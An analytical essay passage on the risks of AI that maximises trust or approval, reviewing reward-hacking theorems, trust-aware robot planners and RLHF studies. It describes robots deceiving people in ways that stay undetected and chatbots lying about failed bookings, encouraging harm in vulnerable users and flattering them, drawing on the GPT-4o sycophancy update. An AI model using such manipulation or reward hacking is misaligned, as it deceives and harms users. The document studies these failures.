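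Agreement and stated trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people with higher agreement and trust were less likely to report an error. This is partly desirable, because people who notice an error should trust the system less. But many people did not notice the errors. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions but only 39% of those with omissions. Average trust in the explanations with omissions was 2.86 out of 7, not far below the 3.23 for sound reasoning. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but barely changed their stated trust.

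Two indicators may rise together for a reason unrelated to the answer's quality, such as the user liking the answer. An AI trying to keep both high would score better by leaving out a fact the user won't like than by making up something the user wants to hear.

### Adding the indicators together

Combining indicators helps against some kinds of cheating. A bribe, for example, may change what people write on a survey without making them follow the AI's advice. But flattery may raise every indicator, because people may say they trust a flatterer, come back for more and follow advice that suits them.

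The figures below are invented. Each indicator runs from 0 to 1, and the combined score is their unweighted average. The last column shows warranted trust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it.

| Strategy | Stated trust | Use | Advice followed | Combined score | Warranted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Bribery | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.1 |

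An AI that maximises the combined score will choose flattery, even though flattery earns the least warranted trust. Changing the weights won't fix this, because flattery scores 0.8 and honest help scores at most 0.7 under any non-negative weights that add up to 1.

One could also use a stricter rule than the average. Verí proposes *non-compensatory* rules for judging whether workers use AI competently, under which a high mark in one area can't make up for a low mark in another. A similar rule for trust might count only an AI's lowest indicator. Bribery would then score 0.4, below honest help at 0.5, but flattery would still score 0.8 because none of its indicators is low.

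The designer needs an indicator on which flattery scores badly. Suppose a fourth indicator measures the share of the AI's *wrong* advice that people reject, and honest help scores 0.8 on it while flattery scores 0.1. Honest help then averages 0.65, narrowly ahead of flattery at 0.625. Under the lowest-indicator rule, honest help wins easily, by 0.5 to 0.1.

This would be real progress, but someone has to identify the wrong advice, which gets harder as the AI's knowledge surpasses its examiners'. The AI could also plant a few obvious mistakes for people to catch, which would raise its score on the fourth indicator without making anyone better at catching subtle ones. It could also try to answer the survey itself through fake respondents, which is partly a problem of defining who counts as human.

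### What happens to the things a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. In the model, the state of the world has several features, and people want more of each. The AI's score depends on only some of these features and rises when any of those increases. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature leaves less for the others. Every feature $k$ has a lowest possible level, $b_k$. The AI keeps changing the world until its score is as high as it can go.

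Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k=b_k \quad\text{for every feature } k \text{ that the score omits.}$$

Suppose the AI has reached its highest possible score while some omitted feature is still above its minimum. It could reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the score includes. Its score would then rise, which contradicts the assumption that it was already at its highest.

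One example of the model is a recommender system. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the designers include only the first two in the score. As the system optimises that score, overall value rises at first, then falls because the system keeps reducing diversity and well-being. In this example, overall value eventually falls whichever two features the designers choose.

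A trust score based on surveys, how much people use the AI, and how often they follow its advice might omit their privacy, their ability to judge for themselves, and the AI's frankness about its failures. If preserving these takes resources that could be used to raise the score, a sufficiently thorough trust-maximiser would reduce them as far as it could. Adding indicators would protect only what those indicators measure, so anything the score still omitted would remain exposed to the same trade-off.

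A narrower but more objective score has a similar drawback. One reader of the essay suggested replacing "trust" with measurable success at prediction, such as forecasting the stock market, because it would be much harder to game. Von Wendt replied that this wasn't what they meant, since in that sense even a light switch would be trustworthy. Measuring only predictive success would also leave more out of the score.

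Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete score can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The condition is that, for every level of overall value $u$, the set of feasible states at least as good as $u$ is *compact*. Here this roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. They prove that the condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete score and any $u$, full optimisation eventually brings overall value down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

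The proviso about how far a feature can fall is important. Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows this with a small example about happiness and beauty, which works just as well for measured trust $x$ and independent judgement $y$. Let the overall value be $x+y$, let neither feature fall below zero, and let resources limit them to

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best possible state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises only $x$ ends up at $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, for a total of 4.25. If the world started at 3 and 3, the total has fallen from 6. But if it started at 2 and 2, the total has risen from 4, so people have gained slightly even though they have lost all their independent judgement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases. The damage is limited because $y$ can't go below zero. Laws that a real trust-maximiser couldn't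 evade or change might limit the damage in the same way, for example by requiring it to disclose its errors.

Neth also considers the condition too strong in another way, because it excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. He offers a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. The first theorem then implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started. The condition seems plausible for trust. Most people have some ability to judge an AI for themselves, and it would be hard to persuade them that any amount of confidence in the AI could make up for losing that ability entirely.

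Neither theorem proves that an AI would sacrifice honesty. In the model, the AI can always reduce an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise its score. This would not hold for honesty if every lie lowered measured trust by more than it raised it. Kirchner and von Wendt in effect hope that lying does lower trust on balance over the long run.

The theorems also describe what happens eventually, and an AI that stops early may do much less harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that discuss limiting an AI's optimisation power for this reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if the AI changes the world slowly without wasting resources, and if people keep revising the score to cover what currently matters most to them. Von Wendt similarly asked for a safeguard against over-optimising. He said a human would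 know when "enough is enough", unlike the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

Neth's version is to stop whenever things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This works only if people notice the decline and can switch the AI off. The first condition is a particular problem for a trust score, because the score may leave out people's ability to notice.

### When a score cannot be gamed

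*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an imperfect score is still safe to maximise. It compares *policies*, which are complete rules for how an AI acts in each situation. A score is *hackable* if it ranks some policy above a truly better one, the kind of reversal that makes a proxy misspecified. Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and an AI can never make things worse by raising it.

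Some incomplete scores pass this test. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets credit only for the attic and bedroom, the score is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses the order of two options. If it gets credit only for the attic, the score is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail that remains.

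This robot can only choose whether to clean each room. The result changes if an AI can also act at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that a score is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true value does, or if either the score or true value is the same for every policy.

The easiest case to understand is an AI that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow whichever policy the coin selects. Suppose the best policy gets 1 for both true value and trust score, and the worst gets 0 for both. Honest help has a true value of 0.6 but a trust score of 0.5. If the AI follows the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst otherwise, its expected value is 0.55 on both scales. This gamble beats honest help on the trust score but has a lower true value. Such a gamble exists whenever the two scales place honest help at different points between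 the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that can't remember an initial coin toss, and to sets containing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

A trust score that averages several indicators can still be gamed. Unless the average ranks every policy exactly as true value does, some change that raises the score will make things worse. This assumes that an AI can behave randomly, which is plausible because language models normally choose their words with some randomness.

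However, the theorem doesn't show that an AI will find the harmful policy, or that the harm will be large. In the example above, the loss is only 0.05. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts reversals that training would be very unlikely to reach. They also cite experiments in which researchers optimised hand-made proxies and found reward hacking in five of the nine settings they tested. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, which is a simplification for an AI dealing with billions of people.

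Restricting the AI's choices can help too. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable score that isn't constant and doesn't copy the true ranking. A designer who let an AI choose only among ten approved ways of answering could therefore have an imperfect but unhackable score. But the theorem guarantees only that such a score exists, not that a trust survey provides it. The invented table has just three strategies, and its combined score is still hackable.

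### How much a small error costs

A score could be hackable and still produce a world that is nearly as good as possible. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, has argued that this is unlikely when optimisation is extreme, because value is "fragile", meaning that losing just one element of it could destroy almost all of it. An essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* discusses some of Yudkowsky's examples. A future with everything people value except novelty might repeat one excellent experience forever. A future without consciousness might be full of activity that nobody experienced.

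Carlsmith reconstructs an argument for this that takes extremal Goodhart to its limit. Suppose that among the strange options a powerful optimiser can reach, a slightly wrong measure bears no relation to true value. An option's score would then tell us nothing about its value, so we should expect the highest-scoring option to be about as good as one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

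*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example of a tiny error with a large effect, and it fits trust rather well. An agent can wait at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to a final goal, which is what its designers want. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a faulty proxy also gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step at the intermediate goal, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there. With $M=100$, staying yields 5 per step, while going on yields only about 0.1 per step if each visit to the final goal takes a thousand steps in all.

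Trust is often a means in this sense. A patient trusts a doctor to get well and go home, but a doctor who got a small reward for every day of being trusted might prefer never to discharge anyone. The example shows that a slight error *can* be disastrous, not that it usually is, because it depends on the long wait and on the agent being able to collect the small reward indefinitely. But a trust-maximiser that adds up trust over time could collect its reward in much the same way.

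Carlsmith doesn't consider the general argument airtight, because it needs a better account of when and why the two measures stop agreeing. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather unusual kinds of small difference. For example, removing consciousness from a description of a good future may take only one line, but that isn't much like a random typo.

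Carlsmith also worries that the argument may prove too much. People's values differ, often by more than a little, so if every slight difference were disastrous under extreme optimisation, almost anyone's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else. He thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than that, which suggests that some differences are tolerable.

Some errors in a definition of trust would probably do far more harm than others. If the designers set the age of adulthood at 17 instead of 18, the future would probably be much the same, but leaving out the word "warranted" would probably be much worse.

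## Robots that plan around human trust

Nobody has built the system that Kirchner and von Wendt described, but roboticists have written small planning programs that take human trust into account. A few maximise trust, but most use it to complete a task. The programs have so few options that one can work out exactly why each acts as it does, which is rarely possible with a large AI system.

### Trust as a hidden variable

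Many planners use a *Markov decision process*. The programmer lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each result. The planner then calculates which actions yield the most reward over time.

A robot can often see where nearby objects are but not how much a person trusts it. A *partially observable* Markov decision process can treat that trust as a hidden part of the state. The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible level of trust, and updates it from what it observes. To do this, it also needs a model that predicts how someone's trust will change after the robot succeeds or fails, and another that predicts how someone with a given level of trust will behave.

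Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, estimated such models for people supervising a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. They estimated that when an obstacle made the task hard, people with high trust let the robot try 94% of the time, and people with low trust 43% of the time. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to high and low trust, the probability of high trust rises to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.43), or about 69%, when the person lets it try, and falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.57), or about 10%, when the person takes over.

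Before it acts, the robot can use the same models to predict how each action would change the person's trust, and how that trust would affect what the person lets it do next.

### Clearing a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which one and either lets the robot continue or picks it up themselves. The robot and the person score points as a team, as follows:

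| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To build the models, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, decided whether to intervene, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each step. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. People usually let the robot take a bottle even if they distrusted it, since dropping one carried no penalty, but they needed more trust before they let it take the glass. Adding trust to the model of people's decisions improved its fit only slightly, and people varied a lot.

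Chen and colleagues then compared two robots, neither of which ever dropped anything. One ignored trust and went straight for the glass, the most valuable object, and people often stopped it. The other took people's trust into account, so it moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can with the second robot. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, interventions on the glass were 71% less frequent, and nobody intervened on the can. Team scores were significantly higher in both experiments.

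This is a good result for planning with trust, and the robot earned the trust honestly, because it could carry the glass. But average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot, which was maximising the team's score throughout, did better because people trusted it when it reached for the glass.

### A robot that drops the glass

Using the learned models of people, Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass with probability 0.9. If the person lets this robot try, the expected score for the glass is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8. If the person takes over, the score is 0. A robot designed to maximise the team's score should therefore try to get the person to intervene.

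For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues also let the robot fail on purpose with any object and reduced the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. They computed one policy that maximises the team's score and another that maximises the person's trust.

The trust-maximising robot reaches for the glass first. People trust it least at the start, so they are most likely to take the glass themselves then, and they never see the robot drop it. If they let it try, it will probably fail, but an early failure reduces trust less than a late one because there is less trust to lose. The robot can then build trust with the objects it handles well.

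The performance-maximising robot starts with the can, to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person intervenes, trust is already low, so the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If the person lets the robot take the can, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles. By the time it reaches for the glass, the person has lost enough trust that they will probably step in.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-maximising policy scored −1.65 on average and the performance-maximising policy −1.36. The difference is statistically significant but small next to the 9 points lost when a glass breaks. It also depends on the rewards Chen and colleagues chose. At the reduced reward, failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if the person becomes roughly 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original reward, it would lose 3 points, and the person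 would have to become about 38 percentage points more likely to take the glass.

A robot with a sound objective may also start with the glass. The performance-maximising robot did so in an earlier version of the simulation, where it couldn't fail on purpose, because people were most likely to stop it at the start. Once the robot can lower trust deliberately, maximising performance gives it a reason to do so, while maximising trust gives it a reason not to, even when people trust it far too much to carry a glass.

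So maximising trust can conflict with helping people even if the robot can't lie to anyone or tamper with a questionnaire. However, the performance-maximiser doesn't look very honest, because it gives people a false impression of how well it handles bottles so that they will take the glass themselves. The trust-maximiser fakes nothing. The performance-maximiser needs this trick partly because the model treats trust as a single number, so people can't learn to trust the robot with bottles but not with glass. The arm also can't speak, so it can't just ask the person to take the glass.

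Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava tested a robot that could ask for help and was designed to maximise the team's score. Its best policy was to attempt every easy object itself and to ask for help with a hard one unless it was at least 73% sure that the person trusted it. Eighteen people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was also higher with the first robot (50.7 against 44.9), even though its reward did not include trust.

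The robot asked for help when people were likely to interrupt it, and stopped asking once they trusted it. Its chance of succeeding with a hard object was 75% whether or not the person trusted it, so its requests were not quite honest caution. A person who took them as a sign of how difficult each object was would be mistaken.

### Rewarding trust to prevent manipulation

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports simulations in which adding a reward for trust makes a robot more honest. A robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is heavy and slow to put on. The person then goes in and finds out whether there was a threat.

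Two numbers represent trust: $\alpha$ for the person's good experiences with the robot and $\beta$ for the bad ones. Expected trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each site the numbers change as follows:

$$(\alpha,\beta)\to\begin{cases}(\alpha+10,\ \beta) & \text{if the advice was right,}\\(\alpha,\ \beta+20) & \text{if it was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Wrong advice counts double because people tend to lose trust faster than they gain it. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 100, right advice raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52, and wrong advice lowers it to 0.45.

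Guo and colleagues considered a person prone to *reverse psychology*, who follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite. Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot is confident that a site is safe. Recommending no gear would probably lead the person to put it on, but if the robot recommends gear, the person will go without it 80% of the time, which is what the mission requires. The bad advice also lowers trust, which makes the trick more reliable at the next site.

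If the robot's only objective is the mission, it gives misleading advice whenever trust is low. It can be almost as effective when deeply distrusted as when deeply trusted, because in both cases it can predict what the person will do. When trust is near 0.5, the robot's best strategy is to lose trust, because wrong advice changes trust faster than right advice does.

To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the mission reward $R_m(k)$ at site $k$:

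$$R_t(k)=R_m(k)+\lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(A_k),\qquad \lambda(k)=\frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(A_k)$ is 1 if the robot's advice increases trust and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda(k)$ decays from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last, which gives the robot a strong reason to gain trust early. Once it has trust, honest advice is also the best way to complete the mission. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, but it still manipulated a distrustful person at the last site, where the bonus was almost zero.

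When the robot was right about how people would respond to its advice, the bonus lowered the average mission score more if trust started low. With initial trust of 0.67, the score went from −798 to −801 and final trust rose from 0.60 to 0.63. With initial trust of 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833 and final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus was much more useful when the robot was wrong about people. When it expected a person to do the opposite of advice they distrusted, but the person ignored that advice instead, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763.

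These are simulations with no human participants, and the robot manipulated people only when it assumed reverse psychology. When it assumed that distrustful people would use their own judgement, it didn't manipulate them. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for Kirchner and von Wendt's intuition. A robot that isn't rewarded for trust may deceive people whenever that helps with the task, and adding such a reward can discourage the deception.

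Someone still has to decide how large the reward should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, let the designer choose the largest acceptable loss in task reward, $\varepsilon$. They adapted a technique in which the robot receives

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is a score for the state of trust and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When one adds up these payments over $N$ rounds, discounting the later ones, everything in the middle cancels and leaves $\gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1})-\Phi(s_1)$. The robot therefore can't profit by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back. The total depends only on where trust starts and ends, so a limit on how much $\Phi$ can vary at the end also limits how much of the task the robot will sacrifice. With $\varepsilon=0$ the simulated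 robot manipulated people as before, and with $\varepsilon=300$ it gave honest advice in most situations.

This guarantee limits the damage to the task if the designer has specified the task correctly and the model of people is accurate, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. In both studies, honesty comes from the rule for updating trust. The person always finds out whether the advice was right, and trust rises only if it was, so rewarding trust amounts to rewarding accuracy, and the robot would gain nothing from flattery.

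### Deception that nobody discovers

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a situation in which people don't always find out whether a robot's advice was right. In its version of the card game Cheat, an opponent puts cards face down and announces what they are, perhaps falsely. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises its human teammate whether to challenge. If the teammate challenges, the players turn the cards over and the teammate's trust in the robot changes. Otherwise, the cards stay face down and trust stays the same.

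Yu and colleagues trained robots with three different rewards and counted how often each of them successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate.

| Reward | Opponent cheating | Opponent not cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Team score only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Score plus trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Score plus trust, but only while trust is low | 192 | 1,468 |

When the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against a challenge, the distrustful teammate challenges anyway, and the cards show that the advice was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the robot recommends a challenge, the teammate refuses, and nobody sees the cards. Rewarding trust therefore reduced manipulation from 3,938 cases to 1,660 with the last reward, but the share of cases that stayed hidden rose from 12% to 88%.

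Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance, and it may be one within the game. But it is a worrying model for a trust-maximiser, because the trust term discourages only deception that people can discover. The players were simulated, and real people might become suspicious for other reasons, such as noticing that the robot's advice is strange. Still, the robot learned which kinds of bad advice were safe to give just from 8,000 recorded games.

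Trust can also depend on what a robot says about its failures. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, fitted a trust model to 16 people working with simulated hospital delivery robots that failed a quarter of the time. After a failure, the robot either gave a short or long explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied making a mistake. In the fitted model, high trust stayed high with probability 0.88 after a denial, 0.83 after a short explanation, 0.74 after a long explanation and 0.67 after an apology with a promise. Low trust never recovered after a denial, but it recovered with probability 0.10 after a long explanation.

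A planner that maximised trust using this model would deny its failures to people who trusted it and explain them at length to people who didn't. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people, but the planner would still use them unless somebody wrote this advice into its objective.

Sixteen people are too few to settle which reply works best, and other experiments have produced conflicting results. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which an apology that accepted blame did better than a denial, and a denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study in which robots repaired trust best by blaming external factors and worst by admitting a failure of integrity. The best reply probably depends on the person and the failure. A planner could learn from its own conversations which excuses work on which people.

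### What robots do with a trusting partner

This matters mainly because people who trust a robot aren't necessarily safe with it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots that receive no reward for trust but know that their partner is trusting. A trusting partner, in their sense, takes the robot's actions at face value and doesn't consider that they may be meant to influence anyone.

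In the main example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. Carrying two plates is easy for the robot, so it would normally bring two each round. If the person is trusting, the robot brings only one. The person concludes that carrying plates must be hard for the robot and brings two in the next round. The robot's payoff rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the person's falls from 4 to 2. A fully rational person who expected the robot to find carrying easy would recognise the deception and get 4, but a fully rational person with no idea what to expect would also be misled.

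Being misled isn't always bad for the person. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table together, the robot sometimes pushed the wrong way to make the person take over, and both did better than with the more straightforward strategies. They also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it on purpose to get them more involved. The volunteers did become more involved, but the pendulum was upright less of the time. They wrongly believed that keeping it upright wasn't the robot's goal, yet they rated their understanding of the robot about as highly as when it simply helped.

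Losey and Sadigh think such robots could be useful in rehabilitation, where a machine that helps too much does the patient no good. That seems right, but only if the robot has a good purpose. A trust-maximiser would create a great many trusting people, and its purpose would be to make them trust it even more.

An experiment with cars had a more benign result. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people in a driving simulator repeatedly meet an automated car that was trying to merge into their lane. One version maximised trust, which in this planner mostly meant being predictable. Another was deliberately unpredictable, because uncertain drivers give way. A third switched between the two. On a scale of 1 to 7, median trust was 5 for the trust-maximising version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched.

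The trust-maximising car earned the most trust, but drivers learned that it would yield and increasingly refused to let it in. Maximising trust made the car worse at its own task, though it deceived nobody. This may happen when a system can gain trust only by behaving predictably and giving way.

### From a table to an AGI

We can learn little about an AGI from the sizes of these effects, because they depend on invented rewards and small samples, and most of the models assume that trust is one number that changes in the same way for everybody. Trust can also depend on how a robot fails. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot dropping objects, freezing or picking the wrong thing, and asked them to bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Different failures reduced the robot's perceived reliability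 by different amounts, and later successes restored it. A planner that modelled these effects could choose which failure to stage and when to follow it with successes.

The process that produced the planners' behaviour is more likely to carry over to more capable systems. Chen and colleagues' robot failed on purpose, and Yu and colleagues' robot deceived people only about cards that stayed face down. Nobody programmed in either behaviour. Both came from a reward, a model of people and a search for the best action. A more capable system would have a better model and many more actions to search through, so it should find at least as many strategies of this kind. Whether it would use them depends on its objective and on what it expected to happen if people found out.

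The small models mostly leave out the risk that people will suspect manipulation or stop using the robot because of it. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them deliberately, so their model excludes the possibility that someone who watches it drop three bottles will suspect it meant to. Guo, Shi and Yang warn that manipulation could eventually lead people to stop using the robot, but the simulated person in their study never does. A system that accounted for this risk might become more honest or more careful to avoid being caught.

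Real people also adapt. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots using a fixed model of people influenced them for the first few encounters, after which people learned to ignore or avoid the robot. This is reassuring about crude manipulation, but Sagheb and colleagues then built planners that also predicted how people would adapt. These kept their influence more effectively over more than 25 encounters, in studies with 11 and 20 participants.

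Finally, most of these robots can only move objects or choose between a few fixed messages. A chatbot chooses which facts to mention in every answer, which a robot arm with five objects to move never has to do.

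## Chatbots trained on approval

Companies already train chatbots to earn something close to trust, the approval of people who read their answers. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A company starts with a language model that can write fluent text and collects people's judgements of its answers, often by asking which of two is better. Because paying people to read every answer would cost too much, the company then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

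*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards in this process. $R^*$ is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgement of a person, who is usually short of time and may like flattery. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's imitation of that judgement, and it is the only one that the training uses. So the chatbot optimises a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for what the developers want. If people slightly overrate confident answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

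Approval resembles trust as a target. Both are favourable attitudes that developers have to infer from outward signs, and a system can raise either one by deserving it or by influencing the person who gives it. But approval is a judgement of an answer someone has already read, while trust is an attitude towards the system itself and involves accepting some risk about what it will do next. A customer can enjoy a salesman's compliments without trusting him with a deposit, and a patient can trust a doctor whose advice to stop drinking she would have given a thumbs-down. Ordinary approval training also covers a shorter time span, roughly equivalent to counting one moment in the formula for the trust-maximiser's goal and ignoring the rest of the sum.

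### Convincing the raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and paid people to judge each answer within three minutes and each program within ten. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but the output was hardly any more correct. In one version of the question task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests people ran.

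This result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off very early. For about 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, although that model learned very little. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or re-run the programming task with repairs, so they haven't refuted everything in the original paper, but its main finding looks fragile.

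The repaired experiment is mildly encouraging for the trust proposal. When the system has the facts and the judge can check them, giving correct answers may be the easiest way to win approval. But a trust-maximiser would often advise people who couldn't check the facts.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that the real products that have misled people in this way were trained on feedback from ordinary users, not paid raters. A model normally knows nothing about the paid rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, so a model trained on user feedback can learn to fit its tricks to the person.

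### Singling out susceptible users

Micah Carroll, one of the three who re-examined that code, had earlier co-written *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). He and his colleagues took a small model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

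In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted encouragement to use drugs, steal or become violent, and it learned to encourage them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

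Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot identified these users from what it knew about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

One can see why by writing $R_i(a)$ for the rating that user $i$ gives to response $a$. If the chatbot can tell users apart, the highest total it can reach is

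$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i R_i(\pi(i))=\sum_i\max_a R_i(a),$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the response it chooses for user $i$. The best policy gives each person whatever that person rates most highly. If vulnerable people are rarer, less reward is at stake and the training may take longer to find it, but the best way to treat them stays the same. The trust-maximiser's goal, which also adds up a quantity over people, has this structure too.

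The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored like the original.

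No real people took part, and the gameable users' descriptions mostly marked them as gullible or dependent, although the result held without such labels. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. But the experiment gives developers reason to doubt that sensible users' feedback will outweigh the rest, because the chatbot could treat different users differently.

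Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call the general problem *social reward hacking*. An AI does this when it uses social and relational cues to shape what users want and perceive, in a way that earns short-term reward at the expense of their long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a good rating, a longer conversation or the disclosure of something private. Social reward hacking can take the form of flattery or of emotional pressure not to leave. As an example of such pressure, Kirk and colleagues cite reports that chatbots from the companion service Replika have dissuaded users from deleting the app. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends it, because people at least know to guard against fraudsters.

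### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

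OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

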